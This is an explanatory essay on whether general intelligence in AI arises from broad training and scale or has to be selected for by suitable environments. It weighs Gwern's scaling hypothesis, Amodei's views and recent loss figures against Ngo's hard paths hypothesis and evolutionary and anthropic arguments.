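# Does general intelligence come free with broad training, or must it be selected for?

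## What the question means

General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which neither training nor evolution prepared the learner. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had almost none of it because it could only play chess. A language model, a program that learns by predicting text, can do some tasks nobody trained it for. If it is given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, but the last price is missing, it can estimate that price by fitting a rough line through the other numbers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he had watched early models do this.

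The difference may come from breadth, meaning how many tasks a learner trains on and how much they differ in kind. Some researchers think that enough breadth, in a large enough network, produces general intelligence without anyone aiming for it. Others think it appears only when hard and varied problems reward it and lead up to it in manageable steps. A third group thinks the learning method matters much more than the tasks. To test these views, we first need to define their terms, starting with "intelligence".

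### Range and efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two ideas of intelligence that AI research has long used. In the first, intelligence is a collection of skills, and a system has more of it the more tasks it does well. In the second, intelligence is the ability to learn new skills, and a system has more of it the less help and practice it needs to learn them.

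The best-known formula for the range of tasks comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They boiled down a pile of psychologists' definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then wrote that as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that picks its next action based on what has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, a setting with rules, possible actions and a score, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum over all of E of each V multiplied by its weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

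Simpler environments get much more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it favours agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which follows a simpler rule than the polynomial that continues it with 58.

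Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, since such a table helps at least a little in almost every environment. No procedure can compute K, so nobody can work out any agent's exact score.

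Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying endless practice. A lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored could play any video game well if it stored enough situations, but it would be no better at handling something new than when it started. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks not known in advance. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. This also explains why skill at chess impresses us in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would be useful for other things.

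The formula does reflect learning, because a slow learner misses reward while it works out what to do, and that lowers V. But the sum doesn't account for where an agent's head start came from.

Results on Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), show the gap between the two senses. ARC gives a solver a few examples of one grid turning into another and asks it to apply the same rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that the "skill" here is the rule for one puzzle and the "experience" is the handful of examples, so the solver acquires the skill entirely within a single task. Reasoning models now get close to the maximum score on the first version of the test. Yet *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at ARC, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The survey measured efficiency by cost,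 which is only a rough stand-in for the practice and built-in knowledge that Chollet has in mind.

Each sense has problems on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, while definitions by skill acquisition can end up covering only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence". They found that models' results on ARC did not predict well which models people preferred, and they propose to measure generality instead, starting from a model's expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks. They note that systems with similar averages may differ, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. But someone still has to choose the distribution. If it contains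 only familiar tasks, the measure won't distinguish a system that has memorised how to do them from one that could also handle new tasks.

In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, gave a good reason for keeping range and efficiency together. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb. When the tasks are more varied, the examples are fewer or the work takes months, memorising is no longer enough, and the system needs a way to learn more from less data.

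General intelligence comes in degrees and covers some range of tasks, never all of them. Chollet notes that people find short routes between a few points on a map almost perfectly, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write.

### What training does to a network

A neural network is made of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it does. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training tasks. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a computer works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

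The loss landscape is like a map on which each point is one possible setting of all the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Gradient descent is like walking downhill while seeing only the ground underfoot. A local minimum is a hollow with higher ground on every side, although lower ground lies elsewhere. A walker who only steps downhill stays in it.

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Ngo (2020) used this picture to ask two questions about any training environment. How much lower is the ground where the generally intelligent networks lie, and does the slope usually lead there? His easy paths hypothesis is that many environments strongly reward general intelligence and let training reach it easily. His hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, so most networks end up in hollows where they have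 only narrow skills.

Training can stall even when it isn't stuck in a local minimum. The parity function, for example, takes a string of ones and zeros and reports whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of positions is odd or even. A network can represent this function perfectly, yet gradient descent cannot find it in any reasonable time once the string is long. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied a simplified relative of neural networks that has the same trouble with parity. They proved that, for any target these models can represent, every local minimum that uses the smallest weights for the function it computes has the lowest possible error. Training can still stall near saddle points, where the error falls in some direction, but so gently that progress nearly stops. For parity, the error surface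 around a half-learned solution gets flatter very quickly as the string gets longer.

So a solution can exist and earn the best possible score, and training can still fail to find it. Parity is a worst case, though, and the proof doesn't show that general intelligence resembles it. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found that surplus units in two-layer networks made the best solutions easier for gradient descent to reach, which gives some support to the view that larger networks help.

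Modern language models go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict a very large body of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to reward become more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements, or from an automatic check on whether a sum is right or code works.

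In-context learning is different because it happens after training. The model picks up a new task from examples in its input, and its weights don't change. The house prices are one example, and *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test under controlled conditions. Language models were given 50 examples of a randomly chosen linear function and asked for the 51st output, and this was repeated 100 times. When only one of three input variables mattered, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, the usual statistical method for this task, and 5.32 for random forests, a standard machine-learning method. The models struggled when the outputs came from randomly wired neural networks. The linear result is impressive, but fitting lines to numbers was probably a familiar kind of task for the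 model, even though each function was new.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. It is near when the tasks are alike, as when a network that can recognise cars learns to recognise trucks more easily. It is far when the tasks are different. Schools once taught Latin in the hope of far transfer, to strengthen reasoning in general. Transfer can also be negative, as when a driver used to a manual car tries to press a clutch pedal in an automatic. General intelligence needs far transfer, because near transfer alone would extend a learner's skill only to tasks similar to those it had practised.

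### What "free" and "selected for" can mean

Someone who says that general intelligence comes free with broad training may mean that it is a by-product. Developers choose broad data for some other reason, perhaps to get a better predictor of text, and the model also gains general ability. Or they may mean that general intelligence is inevitable once training is broad enough. The first claim could be true without the second, since some mixtures of tasks might produce general intelligence while others, just as broad, produce only a collection of narrow skills. One clear case would establish that general intelligence can be a by-product. Inevitability is harder to test, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that the training wasn't broad enough, and the claim has little content until they specify how much breadth is enough.

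The phrase "for some other reason" also needs care. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic builds its many RL environments to make the model generalise, not to cover every skill, and he described the broad text of pretraining in the same way. On that account, the developers choose breadth to get generality. The training itself still scores the model only on the tasks at hand.

"Selected for" is similarly ambiguous. Selection could be direct, meaning that developers score the learner on tasks it has never met and favour whatever does well. Chollet wants something like this, and says that anyone who seeks a general-purpose system must "optimize directly for flexibility and generality". Ngo doubts that anyone knows how, because the loss is always measured on some particular task, and he sees no principled way to reward a model for solving that task in a way that would carry over to very different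 ones. Developers can hold tasks back, but once they use the scores on those tasks to guide training, the tasks are effectively training tasks. A program that keeps producing new tasks is of limited help because, as Chollet argues, a new level of a familiar video game is just another sample of the same task.

Selection could also be indirect. Even if nobody scores generality, ordinary training favours a general method when only a general method does well on the tasks. This fails if a narrow method also does well. In the 1970s many researchers thought chess required a general method, but specialised programs came to play it well. Training must also be able to find the general method. Gradient descent can fail to learn parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) even when the network is able to compute it.

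Once the terms are split like this, both slogans can be true. Suppose that only a general method can predict a vast range of text really well. Then developers would get general intelligence without designing anything for it, and training would still have selected for it because it lowered the loss. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether the broad tasks that developers would choose anyway reward general intelligence and lead to it, or whether somebody has to find or build special ones.

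### Why the answer matters

The answer bears on how soon very capable systems will arrive. Forecasters tend to focus on computing power and algorithms, and Ngo argued that they were neglecting training environments as a possible bottleneck. If the right environments are rare, researchers could have all the computing power they want and still not know what to train on. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the hard paths hypothesis was a central reason he expected AGI later than many colleagues did. He added that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had made him less sure of the hypothesis and led him to expect AGI sooner than he had before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments mattered less than he had thought.

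In 2026 Amodei told Patel he saw a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Some of his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Developers can't easily reward a model for doing such work well, so his forecast relies on ability carrying over from tasks they can score.

How much influence the people who choose the tasks have also depends on the answer. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, their choices may only slightly change when it arrives, and keeping a good set of tasks secret would achieve almost nothing. If easy paths are rare, a useful idea about training environments could matter more than a data center. One reader of Ngo's essay asked anyone with such an idea not to "shout it from the rooftops", for fear that it would speed up powerful systems more than it helped to make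 them safe. Ngo thought the bar for keeping quiet should be pretty high. He would hold back a trick that made random environments much easier to generate, but he was happy to discuss in public whether training should involve many agents at once.

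## The case that breadth and scale are enough

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was mostly a bigger GPT-2. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on the same task, predicting what comes next in text from the internet. Yet GPT-3 could unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

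In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen took this as strong evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the old and unpopular idea that ever larger networks trained on enough varied data will develop general intelligence. On this view, researchers already have good enough learning methods but lack size, data and computing power. Complicated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. Gwern contrasted this with DeepMind's approach at the time, which also valued large networks but assumed that researchers would have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

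### Why general methods should win

Gwern pictures a large network as a huge collection of small sub-models, each with its own way of predicting the data. Early in training, the most successful ones memorise answers or use superficial patterns, because these are quick to learn and take up little room. In his example of addition, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for adding, so memorising them works just as well at first. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and a lookup table covering them all would be enormous, while the procedure would stay the same size. With enough data and a large enough network, the procedure predicts better in less space and replaces memorisation.

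The same competition then occurs one level up. Internet text contains many small tasks that differ slightly from one another, and a model also lacks the room to store a separate method for each. It does better with a method for working out the task from the examples at hand. Gwern thinks GPT-3 learned such methods, while GPT-2 was too small or had too little training to do so.

The data has to force a network to learn a general method, because "neural nets are lazy". A network trained on thousands of pictures of dogs and thousands of cats can learn to recognise each without learning what they have in common. If thousands of ferrets are added, it can learn those separately too. When problems are very rare, the network sees too few of them to do more than memorise the answers. Gwern thinks the problems that reward a general method lie in between, similar to one another but not too similar,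 and that a network may need many of them.

So Gwern's theory relies on indirect selection: abilities such as reasoning have to "pay their way" by improving predictions.

### From 8 bits down to 0.7

Gwern follows the contest through the loss of a model that predicts text one character at a time. If the model gave probability *p* to the character that actually came next, its error on that character, in bits, is

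$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

A model with no idea spreads its bets evenly over the 256 values that a byte of text can take, and pays 8 bits each time. A model that gave the right character a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one that was certain pays nothing. The loss is the average over the whole text. It falls roughly like this:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
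| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, how plurals and punctuation work |
| Just under 3 | Which words turn up near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough grammar and style to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person knows |

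Gwern warns that these figures are only illustrative and come from watching small networks train. The human figure is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next character of a text.

What a language model learns late in training lowers its loss much less than what it learns early. Learning letter frequencies alone lowers the loss by about 3 bits per character. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of picking one at random, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits, because the choice comes up rarely and affects only one letter. Any reader will notice if a model calls someone alive and ten sentences later calls the same person dead, but avoiding such mistakes lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

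Yet Gwern thinks "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases, its remaining errors are ones that surface patterns can't fix. Predicting that ice cream in a freezer will freeze and not melt requires some knowledge of freezers. Predicting the next remark at a dinner where a dozen guests are scheming against each other requires keeping track of what each guest knows and wants. He compares this with how people differ. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, but people differ in how they handle rare, unfamiliar decisions, one of which can land a person in prison. Someone whose decisions are only slightly better on average may be much better at these rare ones.

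There is decent evidence that models learn to use short contexts before long ones. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and checked its predictions at intervals. Its predictions from short stretches of preceding text soon became almost as good as they would ever get, but its use of longer stretches improved much more slowly. In models that other groups had trained on far more data, extra context kept improving predictions up to about 10,000 characters for ordinary web text, though the benefit seemed to level off for poetry.

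However, distant text could help predict words without any reasoning about it, because a longer passage shows more exactly what kind of text it is, and so which words are likely. Scheibner and colleagues considered this explanation and pointed out that it could be the full explanation only if the kind of text narrowed the choice of words very tightly.

### Learning that "just happens"

Gwern supports his view by quoting Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick's group had found networks learning to learn, which he called "something that just happens". He said "you can't stop it" once a system has memory, rewards that shape how it uses that memory, and a series of related tasks.

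*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiments behind the remark. In the simplest one, a small network played pairs of slot machines. Each machine paid out with its own hidden probability, and after 100 pulls the network got a new pair. After 20,000 pairs, the researchers froze the network's weights so they could no longer change. The network still worked out which machine in each new pair was better, using only its memory of its recent choices and rewards. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for this problem, though more than the best possible strategy. When the researchers hid the rewards from it, it did no better than chance. These results come from the best five of 100 training set-ups, so they are better evidence of how well this can work than of how reliably it does.

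In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 forum post about the remark, Rohin Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that nobody can tell which slot machine is better without trying them, so any good strategy has to depend on past rewards. Training that finds a good strategy will therefore find one that learns. Another commenter had first taken the result as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, but became less sure after reading Shah's comment.

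Shah's point makes Botvinick's remark less mysterious, but it also limits what the remark can support. On slot machines, learning from experience helps immediately and in every game, so training strongly favours it. Most of the abilities that Gwern's argument depends on are rarely useful. And the network learned to play slot machines. Wang and colleagues describe it as fitted to its family of tasks, with some ability to cope with closely related ones.

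### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still held the view he had set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The document treats clever new techniques as mostly unimportant and lists seven things that matter. The first four are computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning one a model can keep improving at however large it gets. Two examples are predicting text and reaching goals for reward. The sixth and seventh concern keeping the numbers inside the network stable so that a long training run doesn't break down.

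Amodei's main example of breadth is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, including a lot of fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that kind of writing didn't make models much better at predicting other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and Amodei saw models begin to generalise only with that wider range of text. He illustrates this with the model that fitted a line through house prices.

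He thinks RL is now repeating the same history. Developers began with narrow tasks such as competition mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of work. Results improve steadily as training gets longer, as they did in pretraining. He expects the models to generalise more as the range of tasks widens.

The GPT-2 comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much breadth contributed, because GPT-2 was a larger network than GPT-1 and trained on more text as well as more varied text. The claim about RL is partly a forecast.

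Gwern and Amodei both think a model needs breadth as well as size, and Amodei describes a model that generalised poorly because its text was too narrow. Both deny that anyone has to design tasks to produce intelligence. The people who wrote the web pages were arguing, selling things or explaining how to fix a tap, and their writing happened to contain the variety a model needs. RL fits this view less well, because somebody has to build the tasks. Still, on Amodei's account, developers only need to build many different tasks and don't need to know which ones lead to general ability.

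How much breadth is enough remains open. Gwern considers a version of this question in an appendix about whether networks might come to model things as agents with goals. He argues that a network that only has to predict Pluto's orbit doesn't need such a general approach, because it can learn that one case. He doesn't guess whether adding a few thousand other solar systems would change that, calling it "an empirical matter."

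### Does a falling loss lead to reasoning?

Perfect prediction of human writing may well require understanding. Someone could accept that and still doubt that training will get anywhere near it, because the reward for each step is so small. Suppose a certain piece of reasoning matters once in every 10,000 characters. A model that has it gives the right character there a probability near 1 instead of 1/32, which saves 5 bits. The average loss then falls by

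$$\frac{5}{10{,}000} = 0.0005 \text{ bits per character}$$

Learning the letter frequencies saved about 6,000 times as much as the reasoning did. Memorising more song lyrics and place names would save twice as much as the reasoning if it saved a single bit in every 1,000 characters. A network could keep memorising facts like these for a long time, steadily lowering its loss, and get little better at thinking.

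But tiny savings add up over a large body of text. Saving 0.0005 bits per character comes to 500 million bits over a trillion characters. That could easily justify the capacity the ability takes up in a large network, once the network has learned the easier ways to save bits. Gradient descent still has to find the ability. If a half-learned version saves half as much, training has a slope to follow, though a gentle one. If the ability saves almost nothing until it is nearly complete, as with parity, training may never find it.

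Gwern had similar doubts. He writes that the argument from prediction had never convinced him because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know of several algorithms that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Predicting text could have turned out to be another of these. It might have needed more text than exists, or far larger networks than anyone could build. Or the networks might have absorbed facts without ever learning to reason.

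Gwern replies that scaling worked. GPT-3's loss stayed on the curve set by smaller models, and the model gained new abilities. That is a fair answer to doubts about what would happen in practice, and the models since GPT-3 have made it much stronger. But it doesn't fix the theoretical argument, because the result that persuaded Gwern shows how far training has got and doesn't show that more training will reach general intelligence.

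### Better than people at prediction

The human level of 0.7 bits has not worked well as a target. Gwern found few measurements of how well people predict text, and his best guess was that GPT-3's error was still about twice a person's. From that guess, he extrapolated that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible.

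In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text from the web. People were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56%. A model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses did about as well as the rest. The gap shrank a good deal when the researchers counted only whole words. The odd way that tokens split words may have held people back, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change came from that and how much from a bias in which words they kept. In a second experiment, people gave probabilities and again did worse than small models, though people are also bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

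Models became better than people at predicting text while still writing much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing a vast number of facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) concludes that a model can predict text better than people and still be poor at planning.

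This fits the arithmetic above. A model can beat a person on average by predicting names and stock phrases well, even if it does worse on the few characters that need thought. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a model's intelligence compares with a person's. This leaves open whether lowering the average further would eventually produce the missing abilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in November 2026 that broad training is enough to produce general intelligence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the loss of the company's models on data held back from training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 have shown powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. These numbers can't be compared directly with Gwern's bits per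 character, because the held-back data is the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But Pachocki shares a version of the idea that the last bits are deepest. He expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss nears its unknown minimum, as Mint's *Explained* reported.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with cases where pretraining loss did not predict ability. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1. Kaplan argues that large-scale RL can make a model much more capable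 without changing its pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concluded from OpenAI's own graph that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of the progress came from what developers did after pretraining.

This counts against the view that better text prediction is the only way to reach general intelligence. It is less of a problem for Amodei, who lists reward as a second objective that scales.

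### Could anything refute it?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the scaling hypothesis into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that loss on new data falls as a power law when developers use more computing power. With the exponent that Gwern used for GPT-3, −0.048, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about a tenth. This version could clearly turn out false, since the curve might flatten. But few people would care about the curve if it had no connection with what models can do.

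The strong version of this case is that new abilities emerge unpredictably as a model's loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute this claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model lacks one, a believer can always say that a larger model will have it. They add that an ability may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. If researchers give credit for a sum only when every digit is right, a model that slowly gets more digits right will seem to learn addition all at once. They also doubt that tests made for people, such as IQ tests, measure the same thing in a language model.

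The objection is right about the hypothesis as a general promise, but the record still counts as evidence. If the loss had kept falling for years and models had gained no new abilities, few people would still believe in scaling. The case still lacks a forecast that names an ability and the loss at which it will appear. Gwern complained in December 2020 that almost no researcher would go on record with one. When OpenAI published its figures six years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in a comment quoted by thezvi that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

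## The case that general intelligence must be selected for

In July 2020, Richard Ngo argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that broad training might not be enough to produce general intelligence. He thought that whether a network became generally intelligent would depend largely on the environment it trained in, and that suitable environments might be rare.

### A better solution that training never finds

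An environment offers an easy path to general intelligence if it strongly rewards general intelligence and training can readily produce it. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is that few environments meet both conditions. For example, an environment fails the first condition if a narrow method scores as well as a general one.

The hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence would get the best score in almost every environment. Imagine a learner that faces 1,000 kinds of puzzle and gets a point for each kind it can solve. A general planner would score 1,000, but a half-built one would score zero. A trick that works on only one kind of puzzle adds a point as soon as the learner has it. Gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss immediately, so the learner accumulates tricks. Once it has 950 of them, a complete planner would add only 50 points, and the first steps towards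 building one might well lower the score.

Ngo assumed training methods much like today's. With a perfect optimiser, which would go straight to the best solution, only the scores would matter. He also assumed that developers wouldn't build much knowledge into their networks. This follows the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with lots of computing power tend to beat clever hand-made ones. A network that starts with little built in has to learn mostly from its environment.

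### Hard tasks, narrow skills

Researchers misjudged Go and StarCraft as well as chess. Go seemed to need more flexible thinking than chess, and StarCraft, a video game in which players run an economy and an army at the same time, seemed to need even more. Programs learned to play all three extremely well but couldn't do anything else. Ngo concludes that these games never needed as much general intelligence as researchers had thought. Neural networks are very good at exactly what they get feedback on. A large one can even memorise random answers, so a good score doesn't show that it has found a general method.

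This is a good argument against the view that one sufficiently hard task will produce general intelligence. It is much weaker against Gwern and Amodei, whose arguments rely on broad training, because each of these programs trained on a single game. In the discussion below the essay, Ngo tried to extend the argument to language. GPT-3 had become good at text, arguably without being able to reason, and he called this the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though much weaker.

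Ngo also argued that developers can never train a network on anywhere near the full range of tasks they want it to handle. They can use regularisation, a set of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expected this to help, but he didn't know whether it could turn a hard path into an easy one. Regularisation might help a network recognise a cat in a new photograph, but that is a much smaller jump than the one people made to mathematics, which their ancestors never evolved to do.

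Training doesn't have to cover every case, though. In Gwern's example, a network that has learned how to add doesn't need to see every sum. The important question is how far beyond the training tasks a network's methods still work, and we can't answer that from the history of board games.

### Why human evolution is weak evidence

Humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing an environment for them, but Ngo thinks this is very weak evidence that easy paths to general intelligence are common. Anyone who asks how easily general intelligence arises must live somewhere it did arise. They would find that their own planet had produced it whether it arose on half of all planets with life or on one in a trillion. We therefore know from human existence that a suitable environment is possible, but not how much luck was involved.

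Ngo lists many features of our ancestors' lives that could have pushed them towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence needed all of these together, designing a suitable training environment will be difficult. But it's far from certain that it did, because a feature can come before general intelligence without being necessary for it.

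Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the observer-selection argument. They compared a world where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Whether our existence helps tell these worlds apart depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute.

A coin toss illustrates the dispute. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. You wake up as one of them, knowing only this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone in either case wakes up knowing what you know, so heads and tails remain equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

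Ngo's argument works under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone but fails if the Self-Indication Assumption is added, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that our existence would then favour such a universe by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. They recognise that some readers will object to learning so much about evolution from the fact that they exist. Even so, Ngo's argument depends on rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption, and he doesn't defend that premise.

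Even without the Self-Indication Assumption, some of the evidence survives. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line of descent. It doesn't guarantee clever octopuses or crows, so their existence does count against some ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. The timing of evolution is also informative. Suppose that intelligence needed *n* hard steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Among the planets that succeed before their time *T* runs out, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore

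$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence arrived with 1.1 billion of them left, *t*/*T* is 0.8. With seven hard steps, intelligence would arrive this early on 21% of the planets where it evolves, so our timing isn't very surprising. With a hundred, the share would be about two in ten billion. Our history could therefore include a few extremely unlikely steps, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

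However, they point out that this method can't detect dead ends that evolution reaches quickly. Suppose the first nervous systems to evolve on a planet usually can't develop into anything very intelligent, but spread everywhere and leave no room for better designs. Most planets would then get stuck early, and the few that didn't would show a normal timeline. This closely resembles the hard paths hypothesis, which predicts that networks will settle into narrow solutions and stay there. The timing evidence therefore rules out many kinds of difficulty, but not the kind Ngo is most worried about.

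How often intelligence evolves on planets is also a poor guide to how often it emerges in training. It might evolve on nearly every planet like Earth and still never emerge from a collection of video games. Developers have advantages that evolution lacked. Shulman and Bostrom mention that developers could notice when a population was stuck and give it intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

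### Human-sized brains for every animal

Ngo offers a thought experiment to get around the lack of other examples. In it, any given animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, but its brain stays the same size and weight and uses no energy. Its body stays as it is now, and only the brain's structure and contents evolve for a hundred million years, without any contact with humans. Ngo asks how many species would end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

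This is like giving every AI developer unlimited computing power and asking whose training tasks would be good enough to produce general intelligence. If easy paths to it are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that almost all of them would gain new narrow skills, but that most would never come close to doing science. Some species are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others can't handle complicated tools, or would soon become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would hardly help them.

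Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence is Ngo's guess about how it would turn out. He clarified to one reader that he was claiming elephants, with their huge brains and long social lives, *wouldn't* evolve human-level intelligence, rather than that they *didn't*. That they didn't tells us little, because if they had, elephants would be asking this question about primates. Also, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the first species to develop technology may stop others from following, and humans have already wiped out all the other hominids.

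In slides on the same problem, Shulman gives three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from theirs. There may be a hard step between their intelligence and ours, which would support Ngo's guess. Or the flatworm-like ancestor they share with us may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain by luck, which the selection effect hides. In that last case, every animal in the thought experiment would start with an advantage that an artificial network might not have.

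Ngo himself notes that chimpanzees are so closely related to humans that we would learn little about other environments from their success. Even distant relatives may share something that helped, such as sexual selection or the small storage capacity of DNA, which may have acted as regularisation by leaving no room to encode many narrow skills. So even if many species succeeded, training environments without these features might still fail to produce general intelligence.

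I would expect the fixed bodies to account for many of the failures.

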